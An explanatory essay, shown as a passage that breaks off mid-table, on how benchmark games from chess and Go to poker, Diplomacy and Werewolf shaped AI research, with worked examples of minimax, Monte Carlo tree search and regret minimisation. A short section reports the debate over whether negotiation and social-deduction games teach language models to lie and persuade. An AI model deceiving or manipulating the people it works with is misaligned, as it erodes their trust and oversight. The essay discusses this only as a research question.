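# How the choice of benchmark games has steered which capabilities AI labs develop

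## Benchmark games from chess to Werewolf, and how a benchmark could steer research

A benchmark game is one whose results researchers use as a public measure of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Chess had that role for decades, and Go took it over after 1997. Researchers have since added poker, the negotiation game Diplomacy and the party game Werewolf, in which some players have to lie about who they are. Unlike chess, these later games reward bluffing, persuasion and concealment. This raises the question of whether the choice of game steered research, so that AI labs built something different from what they would have built with another benchmark.

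### Why researchers like games

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod compared chess to the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it breeds fast and because much of what holds for it holds for other animals. Plaat (2026) still explains the appeal of games that way in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs. The rules of a game settle which moves are legal and when the game is over, while a task like cooking a meal has no such rules. Nobody disputes the score, and the classic games also have human experts to measure a program against.

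Games are also fast to run, since a computer can play through millions of board-game moves in a second. Togelius (2016), in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, recalls starting a doctorate on robots that would learn from their mistakes. He switched to games because each robot needed thousands of attempts at a task, at a few minutes per attempt, while its batteries ran down and its motors warmed up.

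Games are now also used to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from enormous amounts of internet text, which may include the answers to a written exam. An exam also stops distinguishing between the leading models once they all score near 100%. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* gave both problems as reasons for the August 2025 launch of Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform on which language models play each other. A match has no answer key to memorise, and it gets harder as the opponents get better.

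Running these matches is also expensive. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan et al., 2026) puts the cost of 147,015 Game Arena matches among 39 models at $1.438 million as of November 2026, nearly three quarters of it for poker. By comparison, Brown and Sandholm (2019) estimated that producing the core strategy of Pluribus, their specialised poker program, would take about $144 of rented computing.

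### What players can see, and whether their interests conflict

In a perfect-information game, every player sees the whole position, as in noughts and crosses or the much larger games of chess and Go. Poker is an imperfect-information game because players hold face-down cards that their opponents can't see.

The other distinction is how far the players' interests conflict. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, as when two drivers compete for the last parking space. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, an employer and a job candidate both want to sign a contract, but they want different salaries in it.

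Social deduction games are a narrower class in which a hidden minority must avoid being identified by the majority, who use discussion and votes to find them. In Werewolf, the minority are "werewolves" hiding among "villagers".

Some games don't fit neatly into the scheme. Werewolf is zero-sum between the two teams and cooperative within each. Two-player poker is zero-sum, and Plomecka and colleagues list it that way. But in a six-player game, two players can both profit at the expense of a third, and Plaat classifies poker as non-zero-sum.

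The value of communication depends on the type of game. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described chess, Go and poker as purely adversarial settings where communication has no value. When one player's gain is the other's loss, neither has a reason to believe what the other says. Deception, which means causing another player or person to hold a false belief because this serves the deceiver's goal, doesn't require talking. Poker players can do it by betting heavily on a weak hand. Persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or does through communication, honest or not, requires a listener who has some reason to listen. Bluffing was therefore already part of the benchmarks with poker, but persuasion became part of them only with games that have allies.

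### Self-play, equilibrium and Elo ratings

Self-play is training in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. It starts with more or less random moves and shifts towards those that won, so each new copy it faces is a slightly better opponent. An early example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from 1992, which played about 300,000 games against itself in a month. That is three times as many as most masters play in a lifetime, according to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*.

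The outcome of this process depends on the game. An equilibrium strategy is one from which no player gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, that means picking each option at random a third of the time. Whatever the opponent does, a player using this strategy will on average win a third of the rounds, lose a third and tie the rest, for an average score of zero. An opponent can exploit any other mix. If a player picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of a quarter of a point per round.

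In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected result. If the rules favour neither side, a player who uses it will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Some self-play methods are proven to approach such a strategy, given enough computing. Brown and Sandholm observe that the superhuman programs for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium, rather than from spotting an opponent's weaknesses.

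The guarantee no longer holds with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with lemonade sellers who each pick a spot on a ring, as far from the others as possible. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space evenly, and if each seller computes a different one, they may end up side by side. The problem is worse when a program must cooperate with humans. Two copies of a program could agree to drive on the left, but that would not help them in a country where people drive on the right. Bakhtin and colleagues argue more generally that in games involving cooperation, self-play without human data may settle on habits that people do not share, even with unlimited computing.

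Game benchmarks usually rank players by Elo rating, a score computed from match results in which the gap between two players predicts how often each wins. On the standard scale, a player who is *d* points ahead should average 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) found a gap of about 430 points between two language models at the social deduction game Blood on the Clocktower, which corresponds to a 92% win rate. Only gaps within one scale are meaningful, because each scale has its own zero and pool of opponents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Game Arena's combined table of November 2026 with 424 points, a figure that can't be compared with chess ratings, where a beginner starts around 800 and a professional is around 2400. Its lead of 63 points over the runner-up predicts roughly 59 wins in 100 games.

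### The milestones

| Year | Game | Result | What winning requires that the previous game did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Chess | IBM's Deep Blue beats world champion Garry Kasparov | (Starting point) Looking many moves ahead and scoring the positions reached |
| 2016 | Go | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | Judging positions for which no good rule of thumb exists, with about 250 possible moves a turn against 35 in chess |
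| 2017 | Two-player poker | Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beats professionals | Acting without seeing the opponent's cards, and betting so as not to reveal one's own |
| 2019 | Six-player poker | Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beats professionals | Handling several opponents at once, without the two-player guarantee |
| 2022 | Diplomacy | Meta's Cicero ranks in the top 10% of repeat players in an online league | Negotiating in ordinary language and winning the trust of allies whose promises do not bind them |
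| 2025 | Chess, played by language models | OpenAI's o3 wins the first Game Arena exhibition | Nothing new at the board; the player is a general-purpose model that must find legal, sensible moves from text |
| 2026 | Werewolf and poker, played by language models | Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash lead the first Werewolf table | In Werewolf, spotting liars or lying convincingly in conversation; in poker, weighing risk with cards hidden |

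Each game through 2022 lacks something that made the previous one tractable. Brown told Scientific American for *Humans Fold* that six-player poker was the first major benchmark that wasn't a two-player or two-team zero-sum game. Diplomacy is even further from that format because players can benefit from each other's help.

The 2025 row differs from the earlier ones in the kind of contestant, and it marks a large drop in playing strength. Chessdom relays the organisers' estimate that o3 played at a human rating of 1686, a decent club level, and the runner-up, xAI's Grok 4, at 1395. Specialised chess engines would have easily beaten both. BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* explains that the entrants were AI programs for everyday use. Chess plainly shaped Deep Blue, which IBM built to play the game, but its influence on o3 is much harder to establish because OpenAI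 built o3 for other reasons and entered it afterwards.

Benchmark games have not shifted steadily towards those that involve lying. Plomecka and colleagues rated ten games in November 2026, and Werewolf was not among them. Five were perfect-information board games and one was a bargaining game. The researchers listed mixed-motive games among those that need broader coverage.

### Four ways a benchmark could steer

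A benchmark can steer research only through how people use it. They can use it to choose among algorithms, devote careers and money to it, reuse the tools and data created for it, or train their systems on it.

The choice among algorithms is the best documented of these. In the early 1960s, two researchers at Bell Labs put handwritten letters and digits onto punch cards and tested other people's recognition methods on them. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) reports that one method with a reported accuracy of 78.4% scored 19.6% on the shared cards. A different method might have looked better on a different set of cards. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses this as the "benchmark lottery", the hypothesis that small changes in the choice of tasks can change how methods rank. Games show the same sensitivity, since the search methods that won at chess produced only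 amateur play at Go.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarks narrowed the whole field of AI. After AI disappointed its US government funders in the 1980s, they demanded measurable scores on practical tasks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise credits DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with making shared tests the norm and so helping machine learning displace hand-written rules. In Koch and Peterson's account, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, eventually won and other approaches declined. But they also say that deep learning won because it benefited most from big datasets and faster computers. It is therefore unclear how much of the result was due to the benchmarks, which were mostly datasets rather than games.

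Visible contests attract money and shape careers. Plaat writes that after AlphaGo, founders created many start-ups, and established technology companies began asking what AI could do for them. Sreedhar (2026) reported in *Sequoia, OpenAI, and Citadel Host Pokerbot Tournament at Harvard* that in November 2026 OpenAI, the venture capital firm Sequoia and the trading firm Citadel Securities were running a national contest for student-built poker programs with a $100,000 grand prize. *Reality Check* (2025) claims more generally that benchmarks can influence research priorities and investment cycles. That is plausible, but an influx of money is weak evidence of steering in the strict sense, because the students might have learned much the same things by spending the weekend on a different game.

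A game's data, algorithms and code can outlast interest in the game. For Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues obtained records of 125,261 games from a website where people play for fun. Of these, 40,408 included dialogue, with almost 13 million messages in all. Chess records are also abundant, but they don't include negotiation. Algorithms also persist. Brown and Sandholm noted in 2019 that, for at least six years, every competitive program for Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, had computed its strategy with some variant of a single self-play method. Google has published the code for Game Arena's game environments, so anyone can now run them for testing or training.

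A benchmark game steers research most directly when systems train on the game itself. TD-Gammon was built only to win at backgammon and was rewarded for winning. This kind of training can steer research in disappointing directions. Togelius describes a car-racing contest whose early leaders were neural networks that had learned to steer. Later winners used hand-written rules to stay on the track and used learning only to memorise the track's shape. Scores rose every year, but AI in general gained very little.

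With language models, outsiders rarely know whether a lab trained on a game. Elon Musk said that xAI had put "almost no effort" into chess, according to The Annapurna Express' *OpenAI defeats Musk's Grok in AI chess showdown*, which cited Reuters. If that is true, the skill that took Grok to the final was a by-product of general training, and the chess benchmark did not steer xAI's work. Because training is usually undisclosed, researchers use proxies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) counts a benchmark as "optimized-for" if a leading lab has publicly reported its model's score on it even once, so the label reflects publicity as much as training.

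### The historical question and the practical one

There are four main views on whether benchmark games steered AI research. One is that the choice of game redirects a field, as when new methods displaced old ones in the move from chess to Go. Another is that games are a means of developing general methods, and its proponents trace today's reasoning models, which use extra computation while they answer, back to poker programs. Critics of Diplomacy research hold that negotiation games taught machines to deceive. Others think general language training would have produced persuasion and deception whichever games researchers had picked.

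People disagree about how misuse (turning a system to harmful ends, such as fraud) and alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend) should affect a lab's choice of game. Persuasion can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Some want labs to choose cooperative games, which would direct their work toward skills that are harder to turn against people. Others want games of deception as safety tests, arguing that developers need to see how well a model lies before they release it. Kelly (2026) makes the second argument in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, which announces Werewolf for Google DeepMind, and adds that the game tests the "soft skills" an AI assistant needs.

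Google's researchers already choose benchmark games deliberately. Plomecka and colleagues had 15 AI scientists score the games they knew from 0 to 5 on six kinds of demand, including planning, reasoning about other minds, and language. None of the six covers how a skill could be misused.

Knowing how benchmark games steered research in the past does not settle whether to use Werewolf as a test now. Someone who believes that Diplomacy added nothing to the persuasive powers of current models can still want the test, and someone who believes it added a good deal may want it even more. The decision also depends on how benchmarks steer research. If they do so mainly through training, a lab can test models on a deception game and leave it out of the training data. If they do so through prizes and publicity, a public leaderboard for lying may have an effect even when no lab trains on the game.

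## The view that the chosen game redirects a field: chess and Go

Ensmenger (2011), a historian of computing, makes the most detailed case that a benchmark game can steer research. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, he argues that measuring machine intelligence by chess had large consequences that nobody intended. Chess programs improved year after year by searching more positions. In his account, that success drew researchers away from methods that would have applied more widely and taught them more about intelligence. He writes that "increasingly no one much cared" even though computers had become much better at chess.

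### The fruit fly comparison

Kronrod was running chess programs on a computer at a Moscow physics institute, and he probably compared chess to the fruit fly to defend this work against physicists who wanted the computer time for themselves. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, played a match by telegraph against Kronrod's institute in the 1960s. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) recalled that Kronrod may have made the comparison to the physicists during that match. According to Ensmenger, Kronrod eventually lost his post as director because of the physicists' complaints.

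Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, helped publish the comparison in 1973. He wanted a standard task that researchers could use to build up knowledge about thinking in general, and he believed that anyone who built a successful chess machine would "have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

Ensmenger takes the comparison further than either of them did, using Robert Kohler's history of fly genetics. In *Lords of the Fly*, Kohler describes how Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students inbred the wild fly into a standard laboratory animal from 1910 onwards. They exchanged stocks with other laboratories, and their working habits spread along with the flies. The fly suited some questions better than others, and Ensmenger notes that geneticists learned a great deal about how traits pass from parents to offspring but neglected embryology, the study of how a body develops from an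 egg. He thinks chess had a similar effect on AI.

But Kohler also stresses that the fly was productive and opened many new lines of research. Since a choice can narrow a field and still be a good one, Ensmenger needs to show both that chess narrowed AI and that AI got little in return.

### How minimax chooses a move

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, set out the method that most chess programs would use, which is to follow sequences of moves partway and then estimate who is ahead. In principle, a computer could play perfectly by following every possible sequence to the end of the game. But Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 such sequences, so a machine that checked one per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

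It makes the estimate with an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. Shannon's example gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The score is White's total minus Black's, so a positive score favours White. If White has an extra rook, one pawn fewer and ten more legal moves, the score is 5 − 1 + 1 = +5.

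Minimax combines these estimates with looking ahead. White wants the highest score and Black wants the lowest, so the program works backwards from the furthest positions it examined. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The scores below for individual replies are invented, but they lead to the same three results as his.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | After the second | After the third | Result if Black replies well |
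|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +2 | −3 | −7 |
| C | +5 | −6 | +2 | −6 |

White plays A. The +6 in that row doesn't matter, because Black would never choose the reply that leads to it. To look further ahead, the program repeats the procedure, taking the lowest score on Black's turns and the highest on White's.

Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. Suppose the program has finished scoring A, which guarantees White at least +1. If Black's first reply to B then scores −7, B must be worse than A, so the program can skip the other two replies. Black's first reply to C scores +5, which doesn't rule C out, but the second scores −6, so the program can skip the third. It has scored six positions instead of nine.

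The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it had tried B, then C, then A, it would have had to score all nine positions. With the best order, the number of positions falls to roughly its square root. With 35 legal moves per turn and two turns for each side, that means about 2,400 positions instead of 1.5 million. The same computer can then look about twice as far ahead.

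### Shannon's two types of program

Shannon called a program that examines every move to a fixed depth Type A, and he expected it to be slow and weak. With about 30 legal moves per turn, three turns by each player lead to a billion positions, and scoring them at a million per second takes more than 16 minutes. The program would also stop at that depth even in the middle of an exchange, so it might score a position as a queen ahead when the opponent was about to take a queen back.

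A Type B program would explore only promising moves and follow each line until the position settled. Shannon sketched one function to test whether a position is stable enough to score and another to rate how much a move deserves attention, with checks and captures near the top. He also cited an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, in which a chess master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

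Ensmenger presents Type B as the approach that imitated human thought, but Shannon preferred it for its efficiency. He wrote that he was not proposing to design the strategy "in our own image", and that a computer should rely more on raw calculation than people do. This weakens Ensmenger's case somewhat, because if Type B was a proposal for playing good chess with little computation, its defeat by a stronger method looks like an ordinary engineering result. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell were the ones who wanted chess programs to simulate human thinking.

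### Why exhaustive search won

Programmers gave Type B a fair trial. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Claude Shannon*, it was the more popular approach until the 1970s. Ensmenger dates the shift to exhaustive search slightly earlier, to the end of the 1960s, and says programmers almost completely abandoned Type B after the program Chess 4.0 won American championships in the early 1970s.

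The immediate reason for abandoning selective search was playing strength. Selective programs sometimes discarded good moves, a danger Shannon had foreseen because a winning sacrifice looks like a blunder at first. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) describes how programmers stopped discarding moves in about 1969 and let the computer examine all of them. He regretted the change but conceded that it made the programs play better.

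Ensmenger adds reasons that have less to do with chess itself. An exhaustive program improved whenever its owner bought a faster computer, even if nobody had a new idea. He overstates this relationship by calling it linear. *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Simon and Seirawan, 1997) estimates that Deep Blue effectively had to consider four or five moves at each turn. On that figure, doubling its speed lets it look only about half of one player's turn further ahead. But small, dependable gains are valuable to people who compete every year.

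Exhaustive programs were also easy to tinker with. A hobbyist could change the evaluation function without touching the search and see within a few games whether it helped. In 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a chess program into 1,024 bytes of memory, and versions of it for home computers sold more than 50,000 copies.

Computers could also join chess tournaments easily, because chess already had ratings, published games and players used to facing unseen opponents by post. Researchers could show sponsors a higher rating each year, which people working on language or logical reasoning could not do. This mattered in the 1970s, when the critical Lighthill report in Britain led to cuts in AI funding. The Fredkin Prize, established in 1980, offered $100,000 for the first program to beat the world champion.

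Computer chess tournaments favoured short projects. McCarthy (1989), in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, observed that the tournament calendar encouraged people to plan only one to three years ahead. Jonathan Schaeffer, a games researcher, made a similar complaint on a conference panel recorded in *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991). He said that people worked on making one component 10% faster, because faster programs won more games, when they could have been building programs that learn.

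### Racing fruit flies

This approach culminated in Deep Blue, which ran on 480 custom-built chips and examined 200 million positions per second. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) put Kasparov's rate at two per second. Weeks after the match, McCarthy wrote in *Science* that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race, which would have produced some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

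Ensmenger thinks research on selective search and on modelling human thought suffered most. He considers selective search closer to how planning works outside chess. Studies of chess players showed that they rarely look more than a move or two ahead and rely heavily on recognising patterns. Chess programmers had little reason to model this kind of thinking, because programs that imitated people didn't win tournaments.

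McCarthy gave two examples of methods that programmers had abandoned or never developed. An early Soviet program could detect that a move had already failed in a similar position and skip it unless something relevant had changed. Later programmers dropped the idea, and their programs rejected the same moves millions of times. Tony Marsland, another member of the 1991 panel, found that nobody had improved this method significantly in 15 years. McCarthy's second example was dividing a position into parts, as human players often do when they analyse the two sides of the board separately and then consider how they interact. He argued that on a board four times as wide, people would play almost as well as usual, but programs could no longer search deeply.

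McCarthy blamed sport, commerce and research funders rather than the choice of chess. He once persuaded a DARPA manager that a student's chess program was useful for studying pattern recognition in general, but the manager asked that the student not acknowledge DARPA's support when he published.

McCarthy wanted to keep chess but change how programs competed at it. He proposed giving every program one second per move on identical machines, or rewarding the program that solved a position after examining the fewest possibilities. David Wilkins, also on the 1991 panel, suggested giving programs the rules of an unfamiliar game at the start of a match, so that nobody could tune an evaluation function in advance. Any of these rules would have rewarded quite different research, even if the game were still chess or something close to it. Some of the steering that Ensmenger attributes to chess therefore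 came from how people scored it.

### Why Go needed something else

Go is the natural comparison because, like chess, it is a two-player, zero-sum, perfect-information game. But the methods that won at chess failed at Go.

One obstacle in Go was the larger number of possible moves. Two turns for each side give about 3.9 billion sequences, compared with 1.5 million in chess. Writing an evaluation function was harder still. Counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning at chess, but all stones in Go are alike, and whether a group survives can depend on moves played much later. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, called the state of computer Go a "scandalous weakness". Four years later, Ensmenger still rated the best programs as advanced amateurs.

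The first big improvement was Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom and other researchers introduced in 2006. The program doesn't need a formula for scoring positions. It plays the game out to the end many times, using quick and partly random moves, and counts how often each side wins. Each round has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the moves that look most worth investigating.
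2. Add a new position to the tree of positions under study.
3. Play a quick game from there to the end.
4. Update the win counts for every move along the path.

In the first step, the program commonly picks the move with the highest value of *w/n* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*). Here *n* is the number of times the program has tried the move, *w* is how many of those games it won, *N* is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and *c* sets how much the program explores. Suppose one move has won 60 of 100 games and another has won 5 of 10. With *c* = 1, the first scores about 0.82 and the second about 1.19. The program tries the second move next, because ten games are weak evidence of how good it is.

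This is selective search, as Shannon wanted. The program tries a move less often if it looks bad but never rules it out for good, so it avoids the flaw that made the early selective chess programs fail.

When AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, it combined Monte Carlo tree search with two neural networks. The policy network suggested plausible moves. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions, and then improved it through self-play. The value network estimated who would win from a given position, which nobody had managed to do well with a hand-written formula.

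In 2017 DeepMind removed the human games. AlphaGo Zero, and then the more general AlphaZero, started with random play and used a single network for both jobs. For each position, the network gives a set of move probabilities, **p**, and a predicted result, *v*. A search guided by the network produces a better set of move probabilities, **π**, and the finished game supplies the actual result, *z*. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

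(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**,

along with a small penalty for large weights. The first part is large when the network has mispredicted the winner. The second is large when its initial suggestions differ from what the search found. A better network leads to better searches, which in turn provide better training data.

DeepMind applied the same algorithm to chess. In a 100-game match in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, a leading alpha-beta program, and drew the other 72. Mackenzie, a chess blogger, studied three of the wins and found that in each AlphaZero had given up a piece for an advantage that took at least 15 or 20 moves to emerge fully. Fixed-depth search tends to miss such sacrifices because it evaluates nothing beyond the last position it reaches.

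AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second in that match, while Stockfish examined about 70 million, nearly 900 times as many. This difference came close to McCarthy's 1989 prediction that search would become thousands or even millions of times more efficient. The reduction in computing was much smaller, because AlphaZero's large neural network needed far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish's formula did. DeepMind also used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games.

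### Did chess cause the narrowing?

The contrast with Go is good evidence that the choice of game mattered. Chess researchers had known for decades that a program might learn its own evaluation function. Shannon suggested in 1950 that a program could adjust its weights according to its results, though he doubted that the known methods were practical. On the 1991 panel, Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build Deep Blue, reported that experts' changes had sometimes made its predecessor worse, and he recommended setting the weights statistically from databases of games. Robert Levinson presented Morph, a program that learned patterns from its own games and looked just one move ahead. Learning remained a sideline in chess because hand-written formulas were good enough to win, which was not the case in Go.

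Choosing Go in 1965 would not necessarily have produced AlphaGo any sooner. AlphaGo relied on deep neural networks, which had succeeded at image recognition a few years earlier, and on processors originally designed for graphics. Neither came from research on games. Without them, the field would probably have spent decades producing weak Go programs, as the researchers who chose Go did. Exhaustive search may have been the best use of the computers then available. Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" goes further and treats search's victory at chess as a success for general methods.

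The choice of Go also didn't lead researchers to the ideas that McCarthy thought they had neglected. He was right that the methods used in chess would fail at Go, but he also wrote in 1997 that dividing the board into parts was "absolutely necessary for Go". AlphaGo had no separate step for doing this, and its networks took in the whole board at once.

Ensmenger's broadest and least supported claim is that search methods from chess came to dominate AI as a whole. Donskoy and Schaeffer (1989) wrote that computer chess had declined from a prominent application of AI to a peripheral one, and Wilkins noted that it received little funding. Many AI researchers were then building expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, and Ensmenger himself contrasts these with chess programs. A small and poorly funded specialty is unlikely to have held back the rest of AI. The history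 of a single game is also a weaker test of such a claim than statistical comparisons across many benchmarks.

AI gained more from chess than Ensmenger suggests. Wilkins preferred Go as a research problem but argued that chess had been good for AI and credited it with search techniques that spread to other areas. One of these was iterative deepening, in which a program searches one turn ahead, then starts again and searches two, then three. With 35 moves per turn and no pruning, all the shallower searches together add only about 3% to the work of the last one. They also show which moves to examine first, which makes alpha-beta pruning far more effective, and ensure that the program always has an answer ready when time runs out. Schaeffer agreed that the technique was useful for other search problems but wasn't sure the results justified the effort put into chess.

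Even Deep Blue depended less on speed alone than McCarthy's comparison to racing fruit flies implies. Simon and Seirawan attributed most of its improvement between the 1996 and 1997 matches to better chess knowledge rather than speed. Simon was hardly neutral, since he had promoted chess as AI's fruit fly for decades, but their point that doubling the speed adds little is sound. McCarthy also acknowledged in a footnote that Deep Blue discarded some moves deep in its search, so it was not strictly a Type A program.

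Alpha-beta search has remained in use longer than the hand-written formulas. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, using a design from computer shogi, or Japanese chess. The *Modern Chess AI Whitepaper* (2026) explains that such networks became practical once programs could update their evaluations with little computation during an alpha-beta search. The search method works very well with a learned evaluation, although Ensmenger's critics of chess saw it as a dead end.

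Ensmenger wrote in 2011 that computer chess had no "second act" like that of the fruit fly, which gained a new role when geneticists began using it to study wild populations. AlphaZero arguably gave it one, and Kasparov responded by calling chess a "Drosophila of reasoning". But that second act depended on methods DeepMind had developed for Go. Chess researchers could have worked on learned evaluation much earlier, and a few did, but it became a priority only because the old approach failed in Go.

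## The view that games are vehicles for general methods: poker and reasoning models

The history of chess and Go can also support nearly the opposite conclusion, that the choice of game hardly matters. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods able to use huge amounts of computation keep beating methods built on human knowledge. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In his account, researchers start by building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps for a while, but then progress levels off, and as computers get cheaper, someone overtakes them with a simpler method that needs more computation. He expects search and learning to keep improving as more computation becomes available.

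Sutton's first two examples are chess and Go, but he draws the same lesson from speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s, for instance, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. If the same lesson holds for such different problems, it can't have mattered much which one researchers picked. Ensmenger regrets that chess programmers stopped studying human thought. Sutton thinks that approach would have lost anyway, and he describes the people who dismissed Deep Blue's brute force as bad losers.

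Sutton's essay is two pages long and relies on examples he chose. Poker allows a closer look because Noam Brown worked on both the game and the general-purpose models that came later. He built the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus with Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on Cicero at Meta, and then helped develop reasoning models at OpenAI. Poker is also the first major benchmark game in which a good player has to bluff, so it shows whether a program that bluffs well has learned anything about deceiving people.

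### Why bluffing is arithmetic

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised in 1950, is small enough to solve by hand. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player can check (pass) or bet one more chip. If the first player bets, the second can call by matching the bet or fold and give up the pot. If the first player checks, the second can also check or bet. The first player must then call or fold if the second bets. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

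Most decisions are easy. A player should always call with a king and never with a jack. The first player shouldn't bet with a queen, because an opponent with a jack would fold and one with a king would call. The hard decisions are how often to bluff with a jack and how often to call with a queen.

Suppose the second player has the queen and faces a bet. Folding loses the ante, for a result of −1. Calling wins 2 chips if the first player has the jack and loses 2 if it's the king. If a fraction *b* of the first player's bets are bluffs, calling earns on average

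2*b* − 2(1 − *b*) = 4*b* − 2.

This equals −1 when *b* = 1/4. If bluffs make up more than a quarter of the first player's bets, the second player should always call with the queen, and if they make up less, the second player should always fold it. At exactly a quarter, the second player cannot exploit the first player's bluffing. The first player gets the jack as often as the king, so a first player who always bets with the king should bluff with the jack one time in three.

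The second player's calling rate follows from the jack. Checking with a jack always loses the ante, since any other card beats it. A bluff wins 1 chip if the second player folds and loses 2 if the second player calls. If the second player calls with probability *c*, the bluff earns on average

(1 − *c*) − 2*c* = 1 − 3*c*.

This equals −1 when *c* = 2/3, so the second player must call a bluff two thirds of the time. The second player has the king half the time and always calls with it. With the queen, they therefore need to call one time in three, because 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3. When both sides play this way, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand because they have to act first.

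The same reasoning works for other bet sizes. On the last bet of a hand, with a pot of *P* chips and a bet of *B*, a fraction *B*/(*P* + 2*B*) of the bets should be bluffs, and the opponent should call a bluff with probability *P*/(*P* + *B*). If the bet is as large as the pot, a third of the bets should be bluffs, and the opponent should call half of the bluffs.

This kind of bluffing works even if the opponent knows the plan, whereas a swindle usually fails if the victim knows it. The second player can know that exactly a quarter of the bets are bluffs and still not profit from it. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR*, a 2023 podcast interview, Brown said the aim in poker was a strategy that opponents couldn't beat even if they knew it. Hernandez (2019) called Pluribus the "most effective non-human bluffer to date", which is a fair description of the results. A successful bluff also counts as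 deception, but the program has learned how often to bet with each hand, which wouldn't help it write a fraudulent email.

### Learning from regret

Kuhn poker has only 12 situations in which a player must make a decision, while two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, where players can bet any amount up to their whole stack, has about 10^161. Programs find good strategies for such games by regret minimisation, a form of self-play. The regret for an option is how much more it would have earned than the player's actual choice.

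*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains the idea with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. A player picks rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, for a result one dollar better, and scissors would have won, for a result two dollars better. The regrets are therefore 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round the player chooses in proportion to these numbers, so paper has a probability of 1/3 and scissors 2/3. Suppose the player then picks scissors and loses to rock. That adds 1 to rock's regret and 2 to paper's, so the totals for rock, paper and scissors are 1, 3 and 2, and the new probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

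The strategy changes a lot from round to round, and an opponent who knew the rule could exploit it. But when both players in a two-player zero-sum game follow the rule, their average strategies over all rounds approach an equilibrium.

In poker, players make several decisions in a row without seeing each other's cards. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that a program can handle each decision separately. For every situation *I* that a player can recognise, such as "I have the jack and it's my turn to start", the program keeps a running total for each action *a*:

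*R*(*I*, *a*) = sum over all rounds of *π*(*I*) × [*u*(*I*, *a*) − *u*(*I*)].

Here *u*(*I*, *a*) is what the player would earn on average by always choosing *a* in that situation, and *u*(*I*) is what the current strategy earns. The weight *π*(*I*) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's moves would lead to the situation if the player were trying to reach it. The method is called counterfactual regret minimisation because this weight is based on that hypothetical.

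The start of a run on Kuhn poker shows how bluffing emerges. Both players begin by choosing at random. The table follows the first player's opening decision with the jack. It omits the weight because the weight is always 1/3 for this decision and so doesn't affect the probabilities.

| Round | Chance of bluffing | Average result of bluffing | Average result of checking | Total regret for not bluffing | Total regret for not checking |
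|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.5 | −1.25 | +0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 100% | −2 | −1 | +0.375 | +0.625 |
| 3 | 37.5% | | | | |

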